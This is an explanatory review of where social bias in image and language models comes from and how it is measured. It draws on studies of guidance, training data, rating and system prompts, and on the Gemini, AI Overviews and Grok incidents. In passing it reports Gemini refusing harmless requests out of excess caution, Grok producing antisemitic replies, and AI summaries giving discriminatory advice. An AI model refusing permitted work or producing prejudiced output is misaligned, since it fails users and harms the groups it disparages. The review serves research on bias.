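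Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, measured how guidance affects gender in generated pictures. They compared pictures at low and high guidance for 25 occupations and four prompt wordings, using American workforce figures to identify the majority gender in each occupation. In FLUX.2, a recent open generator, stronger guidance increased the majority gender's share for 96.2% of the prompts about mostly male occupations, but for only 39.6% of those about mostly female ones. In Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were much closer, at 75.0% and 70.8%.

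Kim and colleagues' explanation matches the arithmetic for a collection that is 60% women. Both generators appear to lean toward women without a prompt, so exaggerating the difference between the prompted and unprompted estimates pushes pictures toward men. When the researchers shifted the unprompted estimate toward men, the imbalance between male and female occupations shrank in both models. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the suspected cause changed the effect.

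### Defaults, indirect associations and thin data

#### What a short prompt leaves open

A model can default to one meaning of a word, just as it can default to one gender for a person. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion usually drew a head of state, often an American one, for the prompt "A photo of the face of a president". But the training captions with the word "president" also covered the presidents of companies, a cricket board and a basketball team.

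The LAION captions for mechanics also support the suspicion that writers state gender mainly when it seems noteworthy. Writers stated it for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. When a user types only "a mechanic", the model's default is based largely on the captions that leave gender out.

#### Associations through other words

A word can shift the gender of the people in a generated picture without referring to gender. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes prompts in which "pink", "child" and reading made pictures more likely to show women, while a person playing music was usually shown as a man. If "nursery" often occurs near "pink" and "pink" often occurs near women, a model could link nurseries with women even if few captions mention both. Deleting the word "woman" from captions would leave such links in place.

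Direct counts from the training data still explain much of the skew in some models, but much less in others. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that simple co-occurrence can predict 60 to 70% of the gender skew in two image models. The speech translation models in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) had to choose a grammatical gender for words that describe people. If they had relied only on the counts for each word, they would have given each term the gender it most often had in training. None of the models followed that pattern closely, so they must have relied on something broader than those counts.

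#### Groups with few examples

The loss is an average over all the training data, so a rare group has little effect on it. If 20 of the 10,000 doctors used wheelchairs, their pictures would make up 0.2% of the average. A model could draw them all badly, or all in one stereotyped pose, with hardly any change in its loss.

In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically that ordinary training of a predictive model on a mixed population can produce nearly the same model as training on the majority's traits alone. They also derived a minimum for the extra training needed to learn what is specific to the minority. Their theory does not cover image generators directly, but the imbalance it describes is common in web data.

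Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern that the model could learn. Facts about small communities seem especially prone to such errors, since fewer pages repeat them. The model may invent a detail, which is a different failure from a stereotype, although a reader may be unable to tell them apart.

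### Do models amplify bias?

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known early evidence that models enlarge the skews in their data. The researchers trained a model to label what was happening in a photograph and who was doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking pictures in the training set, but in only 16% of the model's labels for new pictures. The majority gender's share grew by an average of 5.0 percentage points across many activities, and by 3.6 points in a separate object-recognition task.

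This software labeled photographs rather than generating pictures. It chose the likeliest combination of labels for each photo, much as in the bottom row of the table of doctors. When a photo left the cook's gender unclear, the safest guess was always "woman". Zhao and colleagues cut the amplification by 40.5% in one task and 47.5% in the other by constraining only this final choice, without retraining. This is consistent with the amplification coming largely from the choice of the likeliest label, although a correction at the last step could also hide a fault from an earlier one.

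A generator that samples faithfully has no such reason to exaggerate, yet Stable Diffusion seemed to do so. Seshadri and colleagues measured amplification for an occupation as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. A positive value means that the generated pictures are further from an even split. Across 62 occupations, the average was 12.57 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

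The researchers suspected the comparison was unfair, because their prompts were short and never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the training captions did. They then made the captions and prompts more alike in several ways.

| What Seshadri and colleagues compared | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Short prompts with all captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Short prompts with captions that do not state gender | 8.66 |
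| Short prompts with the captions most similar to them | 6.76 |
| Short prompts with similar captions that do not state gender | 4.35 |
| Training captions used word for word as prompts | 0.68 |

For engineers, the model matched the part of the training data that most resembled the prompt. Women made up 10% of the engineers in the generated pictures and 10% of those in training pictures whose captions did not state gender. The model seems to amplify the skew strongly if its output is compared with all the training pictures of engineers, where women made up 25%.

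The 0.68 figure understates the model's own tendency to amplify bias because it includes captions that state gender. When a caption says "female mechanic", the generator only has to follow the instruction, and it produced the right gender 98.41% of the time. Captions that did not state gender are a better test, and for those the amplification was 2.05 points. With short prompts, the portrait and "at work" wordings also left some amplification that the matching could not explain. Seshadri and colleagues therefore showed that most of the original 12.57 points came from the comparison, but some amplification remained.

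Later experiments show that the same model can amplify a skew or reduce it. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained image generators on small collections with a known skew, so they did not have to find comparable captions. In one collection, each handwritten digit had an assigned background color, and 90% of the training images used it. The generated digits had their assigned color less often than the training images did when guidance was weak and steps were few, and more often when guidance was strong.

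The number of steps also affected the skew in Stable Diffusion 2.1. For the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of pictures matching the male stereotype rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased. Roos and colleagues suggest that using a few large steps introduces errors that sometimes lead to rarer kinds of picture, but they did not confirm this. They also had no training baseline for lawyers, so this result shows only that the number of steps changes the skew.

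Together with the work of Kim and colleagues, this makes it hard to defend a general claim that generative models amplify bias. Models do sometimes amplify the bias in their training data, and strong guidance is one demonstrated cause. Any report of how biased a model is therefore needs to give the settings as well as the prompt and the baseline.

Many studies of newer models cannot establish whether the models enlarge the skew in their training data, because they compare the output with the workforce instead. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. Women's average share fell short of the American workforce figure by 27.1 points in version 1.5, 31.2 points in the later SDXL and 20.4 points in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The gap did not shrink steadily in newer versions, and it could come from the training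 data, the sampling or both.

Language models can depart from workforce figures in the other direction. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia and Hoyle, 2026) found that OLMo 3 made characters female more often than American workforce figures would predict, except in heavily male occupations. The examples used to fine-tune it contained 7.7% more female words than male ones, which Gadhia and Hoyle consider too small a surplus to explain the result. A model's output can therefore have a large skew without an equally large and obvious skew in the data.

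### Whether more data helps

More data of the same kind can help a model learn rare cases, but it doesn't correct a skew. If the collection of doctor pictures grew from 10,000 to a million and 70% still showed men, the model would learn the 70% more precisely. The pictures of doctors in wheelchairs would increase from 20 to 2,000, enough for the model to learn from.

Making a model larger does not reliably reduce bias. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis and Kompatsiaris, 2026) examined 194 models that match images with text. The correlation between model size and performance was 0.68 on a general recognition test, but only 0.05 on a test with several misleading associations at once. The size and quality of the training data were more consistently linked to accuracy for the groups that the models handled worst, and carefully selected collections improved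 results by up to 25% over unselected ones of similar size. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) reached a compatible result in a simplified mathematical setting, where some differences in error between groups remained however large the model became.

Selecting data for quality can also increase bias. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson (2025) studied 131 CLIP-type models and found that the choice of training dataset predicted social bias better than any other feature they examined. Datasets that developers had filtered to improve performance tended to produce more bias. This conflicts with Sarridis and Kompatsiaris partly because the two studies measured different things. Ghate and colleagues measured stereotyped associations between groups and concepts,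 while Sarridis and Kompatsiaris measured recognition errors, and a model can recognize women accurately while still associating them with the kitchen.

Yahia and colleagues found similarly mixed effects in language models trained on 25 different mixtures of text. Removing Reddit posts from one mixture brought the gender scores closer to an even split on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. On one test, keeping only the top-rated 10% of documents raised the preference for stereotypes by 3.70 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.85 points for another. Retraining a model with only a different random starting point shifted the score for stereotypes about physical appearance by as much as 19.44 points, so a small improvement after a change of data may be luck.

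## What later training and product instructions add or hide

A pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions of the same kind, since web pages contain both. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on a much smaller set of sample answers, ratings and written rules. People create this material for the model, while few web pages were written for that purpose. This post-training can add a skew that the pretraining data lacked, or amplify or hide one that was already there.

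### Who writes the examples and who rates the answers

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case, described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the developers trained the base model to imitate those answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors also ranked several answers to the same request from best to worst. The developers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

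OpenAI instructed the contractors on how to weigh helpfulness against truthfulness and harm, so their rankings reflected the company's guidelines as well as their own preferences. The contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. Different contractors, or the same 40 with different instructions, would have produced a somewhat different model.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of respondents who chose it. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate views. The answers of OpenAI's models trained on human ratings had shifted toward those of liberal, wealthier and better-educated respondents. One of these models, text-davinci-003, gave Joe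 Biden an approval rate above 99%, although the survey respondents were divided. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that such models tend to express only the dominant view of certain groups. The models tested are now several generations old, and a forced choice between survey options may not predict what a chatbot writes in conversation.

Training can also introduce a political skew when nobody rates political content. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. These models tended to score left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones. The cause is unclear, but the result suggests that a tuned model's politics may not reflect those of its raters.

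Developers have since widened the material they use. Anthropic, for instance, has trained models on stories about AI. Developers also often have a model do the rating according to written guidelines, which shifts influence from a crowd of raters to the few people who write the guidelines.

### How ratings sharpen what the base model already favored

Raters can narrow a model's output without preferring any group of people. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces this to typicality bias, a preference for text that feels familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes evidence that raters tend to favor answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

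The effect on the tuned model follows in a few lines. Let p(y) be the probability that the base model gives to an answer y. The score that raters effectively give is

r(y) = u(y) + α · log p(y)

where u(y) is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the taste for the familiar. Training then looks for a model with high scores, but it subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of mismatch that appears in the loss for pretraining. The best compromise is a model q with

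q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Putting the raters' score into this formula gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(y) / β)

Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same, so it cancels. This leaves p(y) raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β, which is above 1 whenever raters have any preference for familiar answers.

Suppose a base model completes a sentence about a doctor with "his" 70% of the time and "her" 30%, and both are equally good. If α is half of β, then γ is 1.5. Since 0.7 to the power 1.5 is 0.586 and 0.3 to the power 1.5 is 0.164, the tuned model's split is about 78 to 22. A 90/10 split would become 96 to 4, while an even split would stay even. For a single word, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to two thirds, except that tuning changes the model itself.

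The formula applies to complete answers, so sharpening can reduce the majority group's total share. If the 70% consists of seven different stories about men, each with a probability of 10%, and the 30% is a single story about a woman, then γ = 1.5 lowers the share of men to about 57%. Sharpening favors the most likely individual answer, which here is the story about a woman.

Disagreement among raters can disappear too. In the standard method, if 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's score is higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or 0.405. Training then multiplies the base model's odds of giving A rather than B by exp(0.405/β), so a smaller β moves the model further from the base model. If the base model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model chooses A over B 60% of the time with β = 1, matching the raters, but about 98% of the time with β = 0.1. A modest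 majority among raters could therefore become near-unanimity in the model, much like the approval rate for Biden.

A survey, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), also reports that training on preferences often concentrates probability on a narrow set of answers, which researchers call mode collapse. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, collecting more ratings does not fix this because the raters' shared taste remains. But in that paper's experiments with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples, the model's outputs were sometimes less varied than its target and sometimes more varied, depending on the model and dataset.

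Zhang and colleagues also proposed a way around the narrowing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, then having software pick one at random according to those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues reported that this method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly. Asking for a list may matter more than asking for probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o scored 92.8% for coverage when asked for up to 100 answers to simple questions, and 87.2% when asked for probabilities as well. A small Llama model scored 92.4% and 93.8%. With or without probabilities, a list brings out variety that a single answer does not show, so post-training had hidden at least some of that variety without deleting it.

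### System prompts and rewritten requests

A company can change who appears in generated pictures without retraining the model. In July 2022 OpenAI announced a change to DALL-E 2 for prompts that mention a person but no race or gender, such as "firefighter". In the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely after the change to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. Users soon found that if they asked for a person holding a sign and ended the prompt with "that says", they got signs with words such as "black" and "female", apparently because OpenAI's software had added those words to the end of the prompt.

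Words added to a prompt have a large effect because image models usually follow them. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion nearly always drew the gender stated in a caption. If it followed an added "female" as reliably, adding the word to half of all requests for "a portrait photo of a doctor" would raise the share of women from 8.8% to about 54% without changing the model's learned default.

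Many services have a language model expand a short request into a detailed description. If a request for a doctor becomes "a man in his fifties in a white coat", the language model has chosen the doctor's gender before the image model starts. Some newer generators have a built-in language model that reads the prompt and has its own system prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) found that these generators produced more demographically lopsided pictures than older designs, and identified the system prompt as a main cause. When the researchers had the language model check its instructions for unstated assumptions and rewrite them, pictures from two generators, SANA and Qwen-Image, became more balanced without retraining.

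Extra detail about the scene has much less effect. For *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) used four open models to generate 66,240 pictures of people in 92 occupations, with prompts that gave no setting, a fitting one or an unrelated one. The framing and scenery changed, but demographic cues, typical clothes and tools mostly stayed the same. Three of the four models drew dancers as women in every picture, whatever the setting. A prompt rewriter that only moves the dancer to an office would leave this default in place. Adjectives applied to the person can have more effect, as Vandewiele and colleagues showed with "beautiful" and "corporate" surgeons.

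### Gemini's historical pictures, February 2024

Google's Gemini chatbot is the best-known case of a correction that went too far. Users who asked for historical scenes got Black and Asian people in Nazi uniforms and Native Americans dressed as Vikings. In its first statement, quoted in AllSides' *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024), Google said that showing a wide range of people was generally good for a worldwide audience, but acknowledged that these pictures were inaccurate. Google then turned off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. It promised to test the feature extensively before turning it back on, according to Biometric Update's *Unforeseen algorithm problems give Google a Gemini migraine*.

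In a fuller explanation, Google said its tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range" (quoted in GZERO Media's *AI doesn't understand race or history*). It also said the model had become more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests.

Variety is a defensible default for "a doctor" because the prompt doesn't specify who the person is. A prompt for a German soldier in 1943 implies that the picture should match the historical record. Google had applied the same default to both. The word "tuning" leaves unclear whether the fault lay in post-training, in hidden additions to the request, or in both. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, wrote in *The Gemini Incident Continues* that outsiders may never know how much of the result was intentional. Still, the pictures are good evidence of an intervention after pretraining, because web images would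 be unlikely to teach a model that the Wehrmacht was multiracial.

### "I'm alone with…", August 2026

The controversy of August 2026 began in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results, though news reports often describe it as a Gemini scandal. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, followed up a Reddit user's discovery on August 20. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", the summary's advice was to lock the door and call emergency services if they felt unsafe. They got similar advice about an Indian. Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, recounts that the same search about a Briton produced a suggestion to make tea. Google replied on X the same day that the results were "not what they should be".

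The story reached France on August 23, when the comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video comparing two of Google's AI summaries. The one about an Italian included advice to enjoy the person's charm, while the one about an Algerian gave police numbers. By August 26, the searches journalists had tried no longer produced such answers. On August 28, Capoccia (2026) reported in *L'IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali* that some discriminatory answers remained.

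Much of the public evidence consists of screenshots, which prove that the contrast occurred but not how often. There were also exceptions to the pattern, such as a search about a Haitian that brought the reply that nationality made no difference. *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (Mitra, 2026) reports a harmful answer about a Muslim but not about a Christian or a Hindu, while other users reported harmful answers for other religions. Mitra, who researches search systems, attributes the differences to place, time and user, and possibly to random sampling.

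According to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026), Google told Futurism that the word "alone" had tripped a safety flag, and a search about someone from Virginia Beach still brought up the warning after the nationality searches had become neutral. A safety flag explains why a warning appeared, but not why "African" brought one and "Brit" did not, since both searches contained "alone". Nationality must have made a difference somewhere, and associations learned from web text are a likely cause.

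A wider test supports that suspicion. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, gave the three chatbots similar sentences. All three presented Roma people as dangerous and, to varying degrees, treated the Western nationalities tested more favorably than several African ones. The three companies use overlapping web data but do their post-training separately, so the shared prejudice is more likely to have come from the data than to have been added by each company independently. Google's quick repair is consistent with this, because a company can suppress an answer within days by changing instructions or filters, whatever stage the association came from.

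The web pages that the search retrieves can also skew AI Overviews, a source of bias that a plain chatbot lacks. In July 2026, users noticed that Google answered "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" differently from the same question about a Black doctor, and the political adviser Katie Miller called the result "peak woke". According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026), Google replied that the summary was drawing on particular web pages and that Gemini, asked directly, did not give that answer.

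### Pressure from owners and governments

System prompts are quick and easy to change, so editing them is tempting to anyone who dislikes a model's answers. In June 2025 Elon Musk complained that Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, was repeating the "legacy media". In early July xAI added instructions to Grok's published system prompt to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8 Grok's replies on the social network X praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic slurs. xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

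In its July 12 apology, the company blamed a related but separate set of instructions in the software that fed posts to the bot. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to match the tone of the posts it answered, some of which were extremist. They had been active for 16 hours, and xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. The instructions were what changed, but they could only bring out text the model was already able to write. Grok must therefore have learned the antisemitic material earlier, and its post-training had not made it refuse.

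Two weeks later, on July 23, President Donald Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers language models that federal agencies buy and sets two conditions. Models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and developers should not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order refers to the Gemini pictures of 2024 without naming Google. A vendor can meet the neutrality condition partly by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. It may have to pay for removing a model that breaks the terms.

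The White House budget office issued its guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must put the two principles into contracts and obtain both basic documentation, including a usage policy, and a way for users to report bad outputs.

Because the neutrality condition says "intentionally", it covers instructing raters to prefer one political view, but not the same lean absorbed from millions of web pages. The order also reflects a particular view of what counts as ideology, with diversity, equity and inclusion as the leading example. A developer who removes a correction to comply with the order may expose the skew that the correction was hiding.

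### Telling the stages apart

The most direct way to find where a skew entered is to give a model's base and tuned versions the same task. A base model does not reliably follow requests, so both versions should continue the same opening sentence, with faithful sampling and no system prompt. The shares in this table are invented.

| Men in the base model's stories | Men in the tuned model's stories | Likeliest reading |
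|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | Pretraining produced the skew, and later training left it alone |
| 70% | 78% | Pretraining produced it, and ratings sharpened it |
| 50% | 78% | Post-training added it |
| 70% | 50% | Post-training removed it or hid it |

In the third row, some preference in the examples, ratings or guidelines probably caused the change, because simple sharpening leaves an even split even. The last row could reflect either removal or hiding, and telling which requires tests for hidden associations.

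Such comparisons are harder with opinions than with pronouns. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots, and most came out left of center. Five base models did not, but they often failed to answer coherently and Rozado called that part of the result inconclusive, so it is weak evidence that post-training added the lean. The study also showed that fine-tuning on a modest amount of political text could move a model to a chosen place on the spectrum, so post-training can produce such a lean.

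Comparing the same tuned model with and without product instructions shows what those instructions change. A developer API often omits the consumer product's system prompt, and an open image generator can run on the user's exact words. If the skew appears only in the finished product, it comes from the instructions, filters or retrieved pages.

Companies rarely release the base versions of their leading commercial models. Even a released base model may have learned from web pages full of chatbot answers, or from instruction-style examples that its developer added toward the end of pretraining. So when a base model and its tuned version show the same bias, some of it may still come from the people who rated earlier models' answers. Researchers can check for this in fully open projects such as OLMo, which publish the data and saved models from each stage of training.

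## How bias in outputs is measured

Researchers need to measure bias numerically to compare a base model with its tuned version, or one product with another. Several methods do this, and they can give conflicting results for the same model. They differ in the input they give the model, what they calculate from its output, and what can distort the result.

### Counting default outputs

The simplest method, which produced the figures for doctors, is to sort default outputs by a trait, count them, and compare each group's share with a baseline. The result can mislead if the baseline is poor, the sorting is careless, or many outputs don't show the trait at all.

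Stories about talking animals have that last problem. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six language models the start of a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere and then arrives. The University of Washington researchers varied the animal, the destination and the models' temperature setting, and collected 23,800 endings of up to three sentences. Software found the pronouns that referred to the animal. The human baseline came from 1,327 people who had finished nearly the same story for an earlier project.

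| Author of the stories | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Male share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

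The ranking depends on how one counts the neutral stories. Mistral's model wrote the second-smallest share of male animals, but nearly every animal it gave a gender was male. OLMo 3 seldom gave an animal a gender, and when it did, the balance was close to the human one. Finkley and colleagues argue that avoiding gender can itself erase female characters, since a child would still meet plenty of male animals and almost no female ones.

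They also report that the models were six times less likely than people to make the animal female (2.2% of all the models' stories, compared with 13.4% of the human ones). But the people wrote only about a trip to the river. In the models' river stories the share was 2.8%, so the like-for-like gap is a little under fivefold. The people were also readers of *The Pudding*, a data-journalism outlet, who chose to take part, so they may not be typical.

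In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh suggests that AI companies use neutrality to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases, which is plausible but untested. English speakers often call an animal "it", and almost half of the human stories avoided gender too.

#### Scoring many traits at once

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, extended counting to 47,040 prompts for eight open image models. Some prompts leave sex, race and age open, as in "a nurse", while others specify them, as in "a male nurse". For the second kind, the score is the share of pictures that follow the instruction. For the first kind, the researchers compare the generated shares p with real-world shares q:

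S = ½ · (cos(p, q) + 1)

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of shares match and 0 when they have nothing in common. The real-world shares come from global population data and, for occupations, American labor statistics.

The eight models averaged between 82 and 89 out of 100 across traits. These scores are less impressive than they seem, because shares cannot be negative and so the score cannot fall below 50. A model that drew only men would score 85 for sex against an even baseline. The Stable Diffusion portraits of doctors, with 8.8% women against 39.2% in the American workforce, would score 94. Individual results are more informative than the overall score. For example, PixArt-Σ drew a young white person every time it was asked for "an attractive person".

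Luo and colleagues also compared pairs of opposites, such as "rich" and "poor". They call it ignorance when a model draws too many white people for both, and discrimination when it draws too many for "rich" and too few for "poor". All eight models scored between 62 and 66 on a scale where scores above the midpoint of 50 lean toward discrimination. The researchers attribute ignorance to scarce data and discrimination to learned associations, but sampling settings could increase either.

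Kolli and colleagues, who placed 92 occupations in different settings, measured bias as 1 − H(p)/log k, where H(p) is the entropy, or spread, of the results over k possible labels. An even split between two labels scores 0, a 90/10 split scores 0.53 and a single label scores 1. Equal shares are the implicit baseline, because the formula treats an even split as the absence of bias.

### Swapping one trait

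The searches about being alone with an African or a Briton were an informal version of another method. Researchers write two prompts that differ in one trait, such as the name on a job application, and run each many times. They then compare how often the model gives a certain response:

D = P(yes | first version) − P(yes | second version)

The baseline is equal treatment, so a model without this bias scores zero. Only the swapped words differ between the inputs, so a reliable difference in the outputs must come from those words. It may not come from the trait the researchers meant to test, because changing "Emily" to "Lakisha" may alter what the name suggests about class or age as well as race.

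Tests that have a model judge people individually can also miss a preference. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. It approved of female students taking science 91% of the time and humanities 100%. When it had to divide two options between two people, its choices followed stereotypes more closely. For example, given a Black and a white candidate and two jobs, it tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive post and the Black candidate for the secretarial one.

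The comparison also distorts the measurement. Because someone has to get the worse job, a slight bias that would never change a yes-or-no answer can decide every case.

### Association tests

Association tests measure how closely a model links a group with an idea. They are based on the Implicit Association Test in psychology, in which people sort words by pressing keys. Most people are faster when "flower" shares a key with "pleasant" than with "unpleasant", and the test measures this difference in speed.

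The first version for language software, the Word Embedding Association Test, compares word embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. For each name w, researchers compute

s(w) = average cos(w, career words) − average cos(w, family words)

so a positive value means that the name lies closer to the career words. The effect size is

d = (average s for men's names − average s for women's names) / (standard deviation of s over all the names)

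If men's names average 0.06, women's names average −0.02, and the standard deviation is 0.05 (invented figures), then d is 0.08/0.05, or 1.6. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare tests that use different words, but d doesn't measure how often a stereotype appears in finished text. Companies also rarely release the embeddings of their leading models.

Bai and colleagues therefore wrote a version that needs only a prompt. It gives the model a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as "girl" and "boy", and tells it to write one label after each word. The score is

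b = (humanities words among those labeled "girl") / (all words labeled "girl") + (science words among those labeled "boy") / (all words labeled "boy") − 1

The bias score runs from −1, when every label reverses the stereotype, to 1, when every label matches it. In one run, GPT-4 labeled seven words "girl", five of them from the humanities, and seven words "boy", five of them from science. Adding the two stereotypical shares and subtracting 1 gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

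The words used in a test can have other meanings, which is a particular problem when measuring racial bias. GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words in one list with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", for a score of 1. But the prompt did not mention people, and both words are also colors with long-standing figurative uses. When Bai and colleagues instead used names associated with African or European descent, the models showed less bias. At least part of GPT-4's score may therefore reflect these other meanings rather than bias against Black people.

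### Forced-choice questions

In a forced-choice test, a model answers a question by choosing from a fixed set of answers. The best-known is the Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ. In one kind of item, the model reads about a Black and a white person who are both unemployed, then has to choose who didn't work hard enough to keep their job. The text gives no way of knowing, so the right answer is "can't be determined". The score is the share of right answers, and researchers can also check whether the wrong ones follow the stereotype.

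These tests are easy to run and mark, but leading models now get almost every question right. GPT-4 answered 98% of such questions correctly in the tests by Bai and colleagues. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 99.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model can learn that "not enough information" is the safe answer to these questions without changing the characters it invents in a story.

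A forced choice can also exaggerate a small preference, for the same reason that greedy decoding does. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) found that bias often looked larger when they counted a model's choices than when they compared the probabilities behind those choices.

### Stated and hidden bias

Different tests of bias can give very different results for the same model. GPT-4 overwhelmingly rejected statements such as "women are bad at managing people". But when Bai and colleagues had it invent a couple called Julia and Ben and assign them two workshops, it tended to give Ben the management workshop and Julia the wedding workshop. Across eight models, the researchers found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes and biased decisions for 19 of 21.

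Later studies found the same gap elsewhere. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) tested seven models in English and Spanish. None showed bias when asked directly, but most paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applied the word test to medical topics and found an average score of 0.38 over 12,000 runs. DeepSeek's chat model scored 0.47, and a very small Qwen model scored 0.22. Bai and colleagues had also found stronger associations in larger models, so a low score may sometimes mean a model is too weak to follow the pattern.

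A likely explanation for the gap is that post-training targets offensive statements, which a list of paired words does not resemble. The models in Bai and colleagues' study refused about 20% of the decision tasks but none of the word tests.

#### What reasoning changes

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called reasoning. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the word test with and without reasoning on 15 stereotypes. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.589 to 0.181. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell only from 0.519 to 0.491, and Llama 3.3's did not change. OpenAI's score fell from 0.413 to 0.130, but the first score is from GPT-4.1 and the second is from a different model, o3.

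Apsel and Jones then tried words with no social meaning. "Cause" is neutral by itself but often appears near words like "damage", while "restore" often appears near words like "peace". Reasoning did not weaken these associations, so it doesn't seem to suppress learned associations in general. More likely, the extra steps let some models recognize a stereotype and apply what post-training taught them about it.

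Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, measured the length of the reasoning itself. In one condition the prompt told the model always to sort men under "career" and women under "family". In the other it reversed the rule. The model then had to sort a name such as Steve, and the researchers counted the tokens it wrote before answering. Their effect size was

d = (average tokens under the stereotype-breaking rule − average tokens under the stereotypical rule) / pooled standard deviation

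They ran ten such tests on five models, with 20 wordings of the sorting request. OpenAI's o3-mini used more tokens under the stereotype-breaking rule in nine of the ten tests, 53% more on average, with effect sizes from 0.53 to 1.26. DeepSeek-R1 did so in eight tests, with effect sizes from 0.12 to 0.72.

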